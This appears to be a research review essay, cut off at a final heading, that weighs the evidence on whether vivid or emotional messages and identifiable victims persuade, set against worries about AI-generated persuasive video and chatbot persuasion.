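# Does Vivid Emotional Content Persuade? The Evidence and What It Means for AI Persuasion Risk

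## What vivid content is and how its effects are measured

In persuasion research, a vivid message is one that is emotionally interesting, concrete and rich in imagery, or close to its audience in time, place or the senses. A video of a weeping soldier is vivid, while a table of casualty figures is plain (or "pallid" in older papers). Psychologists have been testing whether vivid messages persuade people more than plain ones since the 1970s, and the question remains unsettled. Vivid messages were more persuasive in some experiments, less persuasive in others, and made no difference in many. Most people would expect the video to change more minds, and Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and Explaining Vividness Effects in Attitudinal Judgments*, described the belief that vivid messages are more persuasive as common among marketing practitioners.

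The question matters more now that generative AI lets almost anyone cheaply make a realistic, moving video. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced one AI-made clip, in which a young Ukrainian conscript sobs that he does not want to die, across a dozen languages. One copy had at least 1.8 million views. Tuquero (2026), for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found at least 11 accounts that mainly posted AI-made videos of American service members, many of them in tears. The accounts had 24.9 million views in total. Political campaigns also use generative AI. A month before the 2026 US midterm elections, Ridout and Franz (2026) had tracked $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) describes an ad in which a Senate candidate appears to laugh at a card reading "Celebrate 9/11".

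The worry is that if one moving video changes minds, software that makes unlimited videos like it, for any cause and any audience, could shift a whole country's opinion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) collects similar warnings from scholars, governments and industry leaders. In one scenario, a hostile foreign actor mass-produces personalised political content until civil unrest follows.

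### From exposure to action

The worry joins five claims, any of which can fail while the others hold:

1. People see the content and give it some attention.
2. They believe it, in the sense that they accept that the event took place or that the speaker said the words.
3. It changes their attitudes, meaning how far they agree with a position such as sending more aid to Ukraine.
4. They act differently: they sign a petition, give money, switch their vote or stay at home.
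5. Enough people do so to matter for an election, a policy or a charity's income.

The evidence on the soldier videos covers only the first two steps. The 24.9 million views are evidence of the first, though a view may last only a second as someone scrolls past. On the second, Tuquero observed that commenters did not seem to realise the videos were fake, even under some that carried an AI label. We don't know what viewers then thought about the war.

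People can also skip steps. One of the fake soldiers asks for a follow and a thumbs-up, which a viewer can give out of pity without changing an opinion, and that is enough for an account that earns money from its audience. A vivid message also doesn't have to pass for fact. The 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, which nobody mistook for news footage, cut from a little girl picking petals off a flower to a nuclear explosion. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) recounts that it aired only once as a paid commercial and still became a landmark. Its fame shows that people noticed and remembered it, but not how many votes it moved.

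Political scientists have long used a shorter version of this chain. Chen and colleagues take theirs from John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. They point out that most studies of AI persuasion cover only acceptance, because the researchers show the message to every participant. That could be a large omission. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how strongly they persuade each person.

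The later steps do not follow automatically either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes correlate with its effects on behaviour. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a preregistered experiment on climate communication, found that emotional letters increased readers' empathy but did not consistently change their behaviour. A result at one step is therefore weak evidence about the next, so a study that measures tears, clicks or agreement should be read as evidence about that outcome.

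### What counts as vivid

The standard definition comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, in their 1980 book *Human Inference*. They describe vivid information as tending to hold attention and stir the imagination because it engages the emotions, is concrete enough to call up images, and is "proximate in a sensory, temporal, or spatial way". In an everyday example from *Beyond the Obvious*, a recent argument with a co-worker is vivid and the company's benefits are not, so someone deciding whether to quit may well give the argument more weight than it deserves.

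This definition makes attracting attention part of what vividness means, so we learn little from an experiment showing that vivid material attracts attention. It also combines qualities that can occur separately. A flood warning for the reader's own street is close to home even in dry official prose. A gory photograph from another continent has emotion and imagery but not proximity. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which concerns personalised AI scenarios that make distant policy risks feel close, is mostly about proximity.

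Experimenters make messages vivid in four main ways. They can change the wording. In *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, Smith and Shaffer (2000) told some students that alcohol slows reactions and so makes an accident more likely, and told others that slowed reactions could end in "bloody, bone-crushing accidents". Experimenters can also tell one person's story instead of giving statistics. Many researchers have expected this to be especially persuasive, and Freling (2014) held that anecdotes often overwhelm statistics even when the statistics are more reliable. A third way is to add a photograph to a text or replace the text with film. The fourth is to name a victim, as when a charity appeal gives one hungry child's name and age but leaves out how many children are hungry.

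The research is uneven across these forms. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, pooled 37 experiments that measured attitudes. Of these, 21 compared abstract with concrete material, eight tested testimonials or stories, and eight tested pictures, sound or film. Named victims are studied in a separate literature, mostly about charitable giving. The forms also overlap. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a three-minute video in which a teacher recalls undocumented students who excelled at school and could not afford college. The video is both a story and a film, and it contains an emotional appeal and an argument. If it persuades people, that result alone can't show which of these elements was responsible. Blondé and Girandola acknowledge the same problem with their pooled average, which combines distinct things that may persuade in different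 ways.

### Why vividness might help, and why it might hurt

The simplest explanation of how vividness could persuade is that a vivid message stands out from whatever surrounds it, so people pay attention and take in more of it. If this is right, laboratory studies may underestimate the effect of vividness, because participants who have only one message to read, and know they are expected to pay attention, will read a dull one too. Smith and Shaffer discuss this defence of the vividness effect and note evidence against it, which is covered with the laboratory experiments.

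Another explanation involves memory. People tend to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Vivid cases come to mind easily, so they should weigh more in later judgments. If so, their advantage should grow with time, and Blondé and Girandola describe an experiment in which vividness had an effect only after a delay. In another experiment they describe, photographs changed both what people could recall and what they concluded, but the analysis found no link between the two, which fits the memory explanation poorly.

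Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, offered a version of the memory account that can also explain why vivid content sometimes fails to persuade. In their version, vividness affects what comes to mind, and attitudes improve or worsen depending on how favourable that material is. A vivid description of a cruise might remind one reader of sunshine and another of seasickness. Both would react more strongly than they would to a timetable, but their average attitude may not change.

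Emotion can persuade more directly, because a reader who feels pity, fear or anger may treat the feeling as a reason to agree, or be moved to act. Stories may also persuade by absorbing the reader, which researchers call narrative transportation, because someone caught up in the events has little attention left for arguing back.

But attention is limited, so vivid content could also make a message less persuasive, because a reader busy picturing the scene may miss the argument. One of Smith and Shaffer's alcohol messages warned that drinking slows reactions "to a snail's pace". The snail is easy to picture but has nothing to do with the danger, so it takes up working memory that the reader needs to follow the argument. Disturbing images can also put people off thinking about a message altogether. Smith and Shaffer propose that vivid details help when they fit the point of the message and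 do harm when they lead away from it. Both sides of this dispute agree that vivid material attracts attention, but they disagree about whether that attention goes to the argument.

### What a fair test requires

Election results are poor evidence of whether vivid ads persuade, because campaigns choose whom to target and viewers choose what to watch. After the midterms, Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported on campaigns that had used AI ads and suffered heavy losses. Those candidates might have lost by more without the ads.

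Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to messages. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the message. The group used for comparison is called the control group, and what it sees determines what the experiment can test. Chen and colleagues' control group watched a placebo, a video unrelated to immigration. Comparing the teacher's video with this placebo tests whether the video persuades at all, but it can't isolate the effect of vividness because the placebo group never got the argument. Testing vividness requires a control group that gets a plain message making the same case.

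Both messages must therefore carry the same information. Here is an invented pair:

> Plain: In the past five years, faulty boilers have poisoned 40 tenants in this city with carbon monoxide, a gas with no colour or smell. A £15 alarm would have warned them. The council should require one in every rented home.

> Vivid: Forty times in the past five years, a tenant in this city has lain in bed while a faulty boiler filled the room with carbon monoxide. They could not see or smell it. A £15 alarm would have shrieked in the dark. The council should require one in every rented home.

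Suppose the vivid version went on: "One of them, a nurse of 29, will never work again." Readers might now agree more because the writing grips them, or because they have learned that the poisoning can do permanent damage, which is a good reason to want an alarm. The test can no longer separate these two explanations. Real studies have the same problem. "Bone-crushing" conveys something about how bad the accident is, and Smith and Shaffer acknowledge that their messages may have differed in more than the quality they meant to vary. Stories, photographs and named victims make it nearly impossible to match the information in the two versions exactly, because a face or a biography is itself information.

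Researchers also check that participants notice the intended difference. In Smith and Shaffer's study, students rated vividness on a scale from 1 to 9. The vivid messages averaged about 8, but the plain one got 6.4, well above the middle of the scale, so the messages differed less in vividness than the labels "vivid" and "plain" suggest. Researchers need to measure participants' opinions, not just ask how persuasive they find a message, because people tend to rate vivid messages as more persuasive than they are.

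In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they collect the data, which makes it harder to test ten outcomes and report only the one that showed an effect.

### Reading the numbers

One study may use a five-point scale and another a scale from 0 to 100. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

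d = (average of the vivid group − average of the plain group) ÷ standard deviation

Blondé and Girandola estimated the effect of vividness on attitudes at d = 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.18 to 0.43. When they removed six studies with extreme results, the estimate fell to 0.17. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 62% of the vivid group would score above the plain group's average at d = 0.31 and about 57% at d = 0.17, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

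| Effect (d) | Share of the vivid group above the plain group's average | Shift on a 0–100 scale, assuming an SD of 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 53% | 2 points |
| 0.17 | 57% | 4 points |
| 0.31 | 62% | 8 points |
| 0.50 | 69% | 12.5 points |
| 0.80 | 79% | 20 points |

The statistician Jacob Cohen's widely used labels call a d of 0.20 small, 0.50 medium and 0.80 large. The 62% is not the share of people who changed their minds, because the same d can result from everyone's views shifting a little or a few people's views shifting a lot.

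The last column depends on the assumed standard deviation of individual answers. An effect of 0.08 SD equals 2 points if the standard deviation is 25 points, which is plausible for a disputed policy. It would be 1.6 points with a standard deviation of 20, and 2.4 with 30.

Many newer studies skip the conversion and report percentage points, which can mean either movement along a rating scale or a change in the share of people who hold a view. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Ordinary members of the public, paid to argue for the policy, moved their partners 4.7 points further along that scale than a neutral chat did. Chen and colleagues use the second meaning when they report that the teacher's video raised support for cheaper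 college tuition by about 13 percentage points, or about 13 more people in every hundred.

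## The laboratory experiments on vivid and plain messages

Nisbett and Ross based their case for vividness largely on anecdote and casual observation. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson checked the claim against more than a dozen experiments and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". *The Persuasion Effects and Mechanisms of Vivid Imagery Inducing Strategies* (Myers, 2009) summarises their findings. Concrete descriptions were not consistently more persuasive than dull ones. Information with pictures was no more persuasive than the same information in words alone, and video was not reliably more persuasive than speech or print. The exception was the case history, an account of what happened to one person, but Taylor and Thompson thought that other differences between the messages could explain its advantage.

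Defenders of vividness replied that the experimenters' vivid messages weren't vivid enough. Smith and Shaffer concede that most researchers never checked whether participants noticed the difference. But a weak manipulation should only shrink an effect towards zero, which doesn't explain why the vivid message was less persuasive than the plain one in some experiments.

### Judged persuasiveness and actual persuasion

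Taylor and Thompson later investigated with Collins and Wood why nearly everyone believes in an effect that experimenters struggled to find. In their 1988 work, participants received a message in either colourful, concrete language or plain language. Myers recounts that those who got the colourful version rated it as more persuasive in general. But they reported no more influence on their own opinions than the other group did, and their measured attitudes had not moved further either.

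The researchers suggested two reasons for the illusion. People remember vivid material better and may mistake remembering a message clearly for being persuaded by it. People may also share a belief that anything colourful and attention-grabbing must be persuasive.

The finding about attitudes is weak on its own. Blondé and Girandola could include only one experiment by Collins and colleagues in their meta-analysis, and it had 33 students. Its estimate was d = −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.8 to 0.6, so a large effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

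### Vivid messages that people overhear

Taylor and Thompson had left open the possibility that vividness helps only when messages compete for attention, as they rarely do in a laboratory. Taylor and Wood tested this in 1983 by playing radio messages to people who were either listening fully or dividing their attention. Dividing attention gave the vivid messages no advantage.

Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, played participants vivid or plain recorded editorials about private schooling and whether airlines should publicise terrorist threats. They told some participants to pay attention and let others hear the recording as if by accident. Vividness made no difference to memory or persuasion among those told to pay attention, but the vivid version was less memorable and less persuasive among those who overheard it.

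Frey and Eagly had predicted the opposite, but they found the same result in a second experiment. Blondé and Girandola put the effect at d = −0.46, which would place about two-thirds of the plain group above the vivid group's average. Frey and Eagly argued that the colourful language, picturesque examples and provocative metaphors interfered with the message.

### Vivid arguments and vivid side details

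Smith and Shaffer thought they knew why those editorials had failed. One argument against publicising threats was that publicity gives terrorists what they want. The vivid version called the terrorists "these foaming martyrs". A listener who pictures such a person on their next flight probably wants to hear about the threat, so the image works against the argument.

The researchers proposed that vivid details help only if they fit the point. To test this, they first asked 45 students to read health warnings and then recall the arguments. Students whose version had images that fit the point recalled 6.5 arguments on average, compared with 4.2 for both the plain version and the version with off-point images. The researchers did not measure attitudes, so this is evidence only about memory.

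The second experiment, with 288 students, did measure them on the airline question. Smith and Shaffer reused Frey and Eagly's images as the off-point version. For the fitting version they wrote new ones that make the threats look silly, such as "a zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls. They also varied the quality of the arguments. One weak argument was that panicked passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. People who follow a message closely should agree more with strong arguments than with weak ones, so the gap between the two indicates how much of the argument they took in.

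| Message (average agreement, 1–9) | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, images off the point | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |
| Vivid, images fit the point | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |

As predicted, the gap was larger with images that fit the message than with images that didn't, but in the full sample neither vivid version differed reliably from the plain one. Smith and Shaffer found clearer differences among students who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, but the difference between how those students and the rest responded fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

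The table also shows that replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised agreement with the plain message by about two points. Adding fitting images raised agreement by 0.74 points when the arguments were strong and by only 0.23 when they were weak.

Some of the 0.74 may come from a better argument, because mentioning the prank caller also gives people a reason to agree. If most threats are pranks, publicising them is pointless.

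Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin took up the same distinction in 2011. Researchers now use "figural vividness" for vivid material that carries the argument and "ground vividness" for vivid material that surrounds it. The distinction is appealing partly because it could explain why vividness sometimes helps, sometimes harms and sometimes makes no difference. But it can also be made to fit any result if the material is classified afterward, and Smith and Shaffer classified the foaming martyr as off-point after they knew that the message had failed. A fair test has to apply the classification to many experiments at once.

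### Pooling 43 experiments

Blondé and Girandola attempted such a test as part of their meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of 43 experiments from 27 articles. Of the experiments, 37 measured attitudes and 23 measured intentions, such as a plan to stop smoking or buy a product. These counts include 17 experiments that measured both. They then repeated the calculation after leaving out different groups of experiments.

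| Experiments included | Attitude (d) | Intention (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Without outliers | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Without those that had fewer than 35 people per group | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Without those in which the vivid message did worse | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Every estimate in these checks is positive and statistically significant, so in one sense Blondé and Girandola are right that they leave the findings unchanged. But removing the outliers cuts both estimates nearly in half, and Blondé and Girandola do not state how they chose the outliers. The last row can't count as a check, because discarding the negative results is bound to raise the average.

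Blondé and Girandola found no support for the distinction between vivid arguments and vivid side details. Experiments with fitting images had attitude effects only 0.09 larger than the others, with a confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.39. That interval includes differences larger than the average effect of vividness, so the distinction could still be right. The test also left out some of the best evidence, because where an experiment had more than two versions, they compared only the least and the most vivid. They list Smith and Shaffer's experiment as having fitting images and an effect of 0.30, which implies that they left out the version with off-point images.

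Vividness had a larger effect on attitudes when the topic was positive, which mostly meant a product for sale, than when it was negative, such as a disease. A simple average of the listed effects is about 0.66 for the 11 experiments on positive topics and 0.23 for the 15 on negative ones. This fits Kisielius and Sternthal's account, in which vividness strengthens whatever associations a topic already has. It gives less support to the idea that pictures of suffering have the strongest effect.

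Almost none of the 37 attitude experiments concerned politics. Nineteen tested commercial messages, 15 tested health messages, and one was about teaching chemistry. In the other two, by Collins and colleagues and by Frey and Eagly, the estimates favoured the plain message. The pooled average therefore provides very little evidence about whether a vivid message changes views on a war or an election.

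### How far to trust the average

Several features of the meta-analysis probably push its estimate upwards. Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported no significant effect of vividness and gave no averages, since they had nothing to calculate with. That is understandable, but it selectively removes null results. In total they dropped 30 of the 57 eligible articles because they could not get the full text or the necessary numbers. Only one of them selected and coded the studies, without a second person to catch errors. Of the 43 experiments, 35 (81%) used students.

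There is also publication bias. Journals tend to publish positive results, and researchers tend not to submit the others. Researchers check for this bias with a funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely but evenly around the average. If the small studies with weak or negative results are missing, the plot is lopsided.

Both of Blondé and Girandola's plots were lopsided. They then ran Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies report larger effects, and got p = 0.07 for attitudes and p = 0.09 for intentions. Because both values are above 0.05, they judged publication bias unlikely. That judgment is too generous, because the test often misses real bias. Many researchers use a threshold of 0.10 for this reason, and under that threshold both results would count as signs of bias. A p-value just above a threshold is not evidence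 that bias is absent, particularly when the plots are lopsided.

The experiments were also small. The published total of 7,575 participants counts people twice if they reported both an attitude and an intention. The sample sizes in Blondé and Girandola's list add up to 5,188, or about 120 per experiment and 60 per group. How many would a researcher need? For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the standard approximation is:

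people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.17, each group needs 15.7 ÷ 0.029, or about 540 people. The largest of the 43 experiments had 445 people in total.

With 60 people per group, a researcher has only about a 15% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17. Most honestly analyzed experiments of that size would find no significant effect, even if vividness worked. The few that did find one would overestimate it, because a difference between groups of 60 has to reach about 0.36, twice the true effect, to be statistically significant.

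If the true effect were 0.17 everywhere, we would expect about six of the 37 attitude experiments to give a significant result. Seventeen did, 16 of them in favour of the vivid message. Some of that surplus could be genuine, because vividness may work much better in some settings than in others, and some is probably due to selection. We can't tell from these data how much is due to each, but 0.17 looks like a better estimate of the average than 0.31, and even it may be too high.

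### Vividness beside other ways of writing a message

A small average effect might still be useful if nothing else worked better. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) compared 30 choices a persuader can make, such as whether to use humour or mention the other side's arguments. It drew on meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants. The median effect across the 30 choices was a correlation of about r = 0.10, equivalent to about d = 0.20.

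They also calculated prediction intervals, which show where the effect in the next similar study probably lies. For someone about to release one video, a prediction interval is more useful than a confidence interval for the average effect.

| Choice | Average effect (r) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| More intense language | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 |
| Adding visual material to text | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
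| Narrative instead of non-narrative | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Metaphor | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.25 |
| Vivid instead of plain | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| More evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

The figure for vividness, 0.15, ranks tenth of the 30 and comes from Blondé and Girandola's own data with the outliers left in. Several other rows are versions of vividness under other names, and researchers who studied pictures, narratives or metaphors separately found effects less than half as large. That is another reason to suspect that 0.31 is too high.

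The direction of the effect is also unreliable. If effects vary along a bell curve, the interval for vividness implies that the plain message would persuade better about one time in six. This is normal for message design, since 28 of the 30 intervals included both positive and negative values. Adding evidence was one of the two exceptions. O'Keefe and Hoeken also tested whether the other choices worked better under specific conditions, but the effects were hardly larger or more consistent, even when they took two conditions into account at once.

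Vivid messages may still persuade people. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that these figures are differences between two messages, both of which may work very well.

Vividness in these experiments often meant little more than concrete wording, so emotion should be considered separately. In *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes*, Ng, See and Cheung pooled 133 samples from 22 countries, with 29,338 people. Each participant received an appeal either to feelings or to beliefs and facts. Emotional appeals were more persuasive by 0.105 standard deviations, or about 2.6 points on a 0–100 scale if individual answers have a standard deviation of 25.

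This estimate is better supported than Blondé and Girandola's. The samples were nearly twice as large on average, fewer than half of the participants were students, and unpublished dissertations gave similar results to published articles. However, the prediction interval is very wide, from −0.66 to 0.87.

Culture accounted for a little of this variation. In relatively collectivistic societies, where people tend to define themselves through their relationships, emotional appeals had an advantage of about 0.19. In individualistic ones, such as the United States and Britain, Ng and colleagues found almost no difference (−0.03). These countries also differ in many other ways, so individualism itself may not be the cause.

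Emotional and factual appeals differ in what they tell people as well as in vividness, so comparing them is not a pure test of vividness. The comparison is still relevant to the popular belief that emotional appeals persuade better than factual ones. In the countries where researchers have run most of these experiments, the two were about equally persuasive.

### What a defender of vividness can still claim

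The average effect of vividness is probably above zero. Even without the outliers, the confidence interval for attitudes runs from 0.07 to 0.27, and 29 of the 37 attitude estimates favoured the vivid message. Publication bias could account for part of that, but there is no good evidence that vividness usually backfires. Someone with a strong argument therefore has some reason to use an image that illustrates it.

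Another fair objection is that many of these experiments did little to arouse emotion. Myers points out that most of the early researchers did not try to, and that the few who did rarely measured the emotion. A student reading a paragraph with livelier adjectives is a poor stand-in for someone watching a soldier cry. Ng and colleagues' result weakens this objection but doesn't eliminate it, because they excluded narratives, and much moving content is narrative.

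The role of attention is harder to determine. In Frey and Eagly's experiment, the recording kept playing even if participants' minds wandered, but a bored viewer with a phone can scroll on. A vivid video might change more minds than a plain one because more people watch it, even if it is no more persuasive among people who watch both to the end.

Blondé and Girandola pooled results on attitudes and intentions, and they say that behaviour still needs study. Vivid messages could move people to act even when their opinions stay the same.

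## Rokia and the identifiable victim effect

Studies of charity appeals often measure what people do as well as what they think. The best-known vivid appeal in this research describes Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced hunger. People who had just earned $5 gave roughly twice as much after reading about her as after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. The result became a standard example of the identifiable victim effect, the claimed tendency to help one specific person more than unnamed or statistical victims. Larger studies have since failed to find the effect.

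### Victims without a description

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1968 about how much society should spend to prevent deaths. He observed that the death of a particular person evokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe ...", but that most of this disappears when the death is a statistic.

Later writers illustrated the point with Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent her family more than $700,000. A dog stranded on a ship in the Pacific attracted over $48,000. These cases show that a single victim can raise a lot of money, but they are a poor test of whether being identified is the reason. We hear about them because they were exceptional, and most children named in appeals never become famous. Jessica's rescue was also national news for two days, so many people had the chance to give.

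A different problem with experiments is that a name or a face also gives donors information. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this by choosing the victim beforehand without describing the person.

In their laboratory experiment, students each received $10 in tokens, and half then lost theirs by drawing a card. Those who kept their tokens could share them with one of the losers, identified only by a number. Students who drew the loser's number before choosing how much to give gave $3.42 on average, while those who chose the amount first gave $2.12.

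Small and Loewenstein then approached 234 people at places such as Pittsburgh's airport and shopping centres, paid them $5 for an unrelated survey, and gave them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. Every letter described the same four families on the waiting list. In one version the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, and in the other it had yet to choose. Neither version identified the family. People gave $2.93 on average when the choice had been made and $2.33 when it hadn't, a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations that was barely statistically significant.

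These results, if right, provide little support for vivid content, because a number on a slip of paper has no face or story and the two Habitat letters were equally vivid. Small and Loewenstein suspected that people feel more for a victim who already exists, but when they showed the letters to another 42 students, those who read that the family had been chosen reported no more sympathy than the others. They suggested that people engage less with an appeal when they have no real money to give up. This argument is also relevant to the later replications.

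### Rokia against the statistics

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) moved from undescribed victims to one who was pictured and described. The researchers paid people on a Pennsylvania university campus five one-dollar bills for a survey about technology and gave them an envelope and a letter about Save the Children. One letter had a photograph of Rokia and a few sentences about her. It promised that any donation would go to her and explained how the charity would help feed and educate her. The other letter listed facts, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi and a 42% fall in Zambia's maize production.

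The researchers also tested whether thinking about the decision would change it. In the first experiment, half the participants read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In the fourth experiment, participants first answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings, such as how they felt when they heard the word "baby".

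| What participants read or did before the appeal | Average gift, Rokia | Average gift, statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first experiment) | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson about the effect (first experiment) | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Nothing (third experiment) | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Questions about feelings (fourth experiment) | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Arithmetic questions (fourth experiment) | $1.19 | $1.54 |

In the second experiment, everyone read a version of the lesson, and the two appeals raised similar amounts. The third experiment added a group who saw Rokia's appeal with the statistics. They gave an average of $1.43, much less than people who saw her appeal alone.

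Small and colleagues concluded that people give to a single child out of sympathy, and that deliberate thought weakens this sympathy without creating any for the millions who are hungry. That would make the effect fragile, since doing a few sums was enough to remove it. The third experiment had another possible explanation, that the statistics made a few dollars seem too little to matter. They ran the fourth partly to rule this out, because arithmetic about moving objects shouldn't make the problem of hunger seem larger.

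The evidence about sympathy is weaker than the evidence about donations. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Small and colleagues pointed instead to the correlation between feelings and donations, which was 0.55 for those who read about Rokia without the lesson and between 0.33 and 0.39 in the other groups. With only about 30 people per group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

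The donation results warrant the same caution as the small vividness experiments, because with groups of this size a difference must be about half a standard deviation or larger to be statistically significant.

The two letters also differed in much more than whether they identified a victim. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) list the differences in *The elusive power of the individual victim*. Rokia's letter had a photograph, told a story, explained what the money would do and concerned a child, while the statistical letter had no picture, gave separate facts, didn't explain how donations would help and covered adults as well. Donors might have preferred Rokia's letter because they could see where their money was going. The experiment therefore shows that one complete appeal raised more than another, but not that the single victim was the reason.

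### One child or eight

In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) had already made a closer comparison by telling students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive drug. Some students learned only that the children's lives were in danger, while others also got ages, names and photographs. Each child in the group also appeared alone for some students, so the researchers could average over the individual faces.

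They argued that identification works only for a single victim. In their first experiment, 247 students said how much they would give. The average was 84 shekels for one fully identified child and 47 for one unidentified child. For the group of eight, it was about 44 whether or not the children were identified. But the averages were erratic. Adding just the single child's age appeared to lower the average to 26 shekels, and adding a name as well appeared to raise it to 73, though neither figure differed reliably from 47.

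A second experiment, with 112 students, showed the same pattern in how much people offered and how distressed they felt. In the third, 78 students could donate real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned. On average, they gave 6.37 shekels to a single identified child and 3.22 to the identified group, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

That last experiment often matters to defenders of the effect because the money was real. But every child in it was identified, so it tested whether people give more to one child than to eight, not whether a name and a face increase giving.

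### The pooled evidence

In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims. The average effect was a correlation of r = 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.10), or about d = 0.10.

Their result partly supported Kogut and Ritov. The average effect was 0.10 when the identified victim was a single person and −0.09 when there were several. The average was also higher in studies that used a photograph (0.07) than in studies that didn't (0.01), but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

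The overall average slightly understates the effect, because Lee and Feeley counted each comparison separately, including conditions like the one in which Small and colleagues taught people about the effect in order to remove it. But even in the most favourable groups of studies, the average only reached about 0.13, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

Lee and Feeley saw little sign of publication bias. But in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed the same studies with a method that corrects for this bias and found moderate evidence of it. They estimated the average effect at r = 0.002, with an interval from 0 to 0.004. They calculated that the results were about 15 times more likely if the average effect was exactly zero than if it wasn't.

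That interval is too narrow to take literally. Researchers would normally need almost a million people to measure a correlation so precisely from data alone, and the largest study in the pool had 12,802. The interval is narrow because the method averages over several statistical models and here gives most weight to those that assume no effect. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the research-reliability blog Replication Index, criticises the method for this and argues that an estimate near zero does not show that the true average is near zero.

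The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the original effect is real. The study of 12,802 people found a correlation of 0.004, and the other two most informative studies in the pool also found results close to zero. The large studies found much smaller effects than the small ones, even before any correction for bias.

### New experiments with larger samples

Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment, in a preregistered study, and found no identifiable victim effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the result as a partial eta squared of 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.003. This statistic is the share of the variation in gifts that the choice of appeal accounts for, excluding variation due to other parts of the design. It was 0.06 in Small and colleagues' first experiment. That is a difference of about 0.5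 standard deviations, compared with about 0.11 at the top of the new interval.

Majumder and colleagues (2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment in an online survey of 2,003 Americans, of whom 1,835 remained after exclusions planned in advance. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Neither identifying the children nor changing their number made a detectable difference to the amount. A single identified child, the combination Kogut and Ritov had emphasised, did not attract larger donations or cause more distress.

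Identifying the children did lower offers when it marked them as outsiders. Some participants learned that the children were American and others that they were Russian, with names to match. People offered identified Russian children 0.24 standard deviations less than identified American children, and 0.19 less than children they knew nothing about.

Hart and colleagues wanted to remove the differences between the original Rokia letters that had nothing to do with the number of victims, rather than copy an earlier experiment exactly. In their second study, 1,085 Americans read the same story about either Rokia or "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each version came with a photograph of one child, a map or no picture. Participants said how much they would give to charity if they won a $50 prize draw. Neither the number of victims nor the picture affected the amount, people's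 feelings or their willingness to volunteer.

Their first study, with 924 people, compared one poor mother, five mothers, statistics about millions, and statistics alongside one mother. The amounts people offered did not differ reliably there either. Neither study found an effect on support for aid policies. Single cases may still influence policy opinion in other settings, as the debate about the photograph of Alan Kurdi suggests.

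These studies are large enough to rule out effects as big as those in the original papers, but not smaller effects that could still be useful. Hart and colleagues had about 540 people for each text in their second study, but detecting the effect size of 0.10 implied by Lee and Feeley's average would take nearly 1,600 for each text. A charity that sends a million letters might care about a difference that small.

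### Imaginary money and real money

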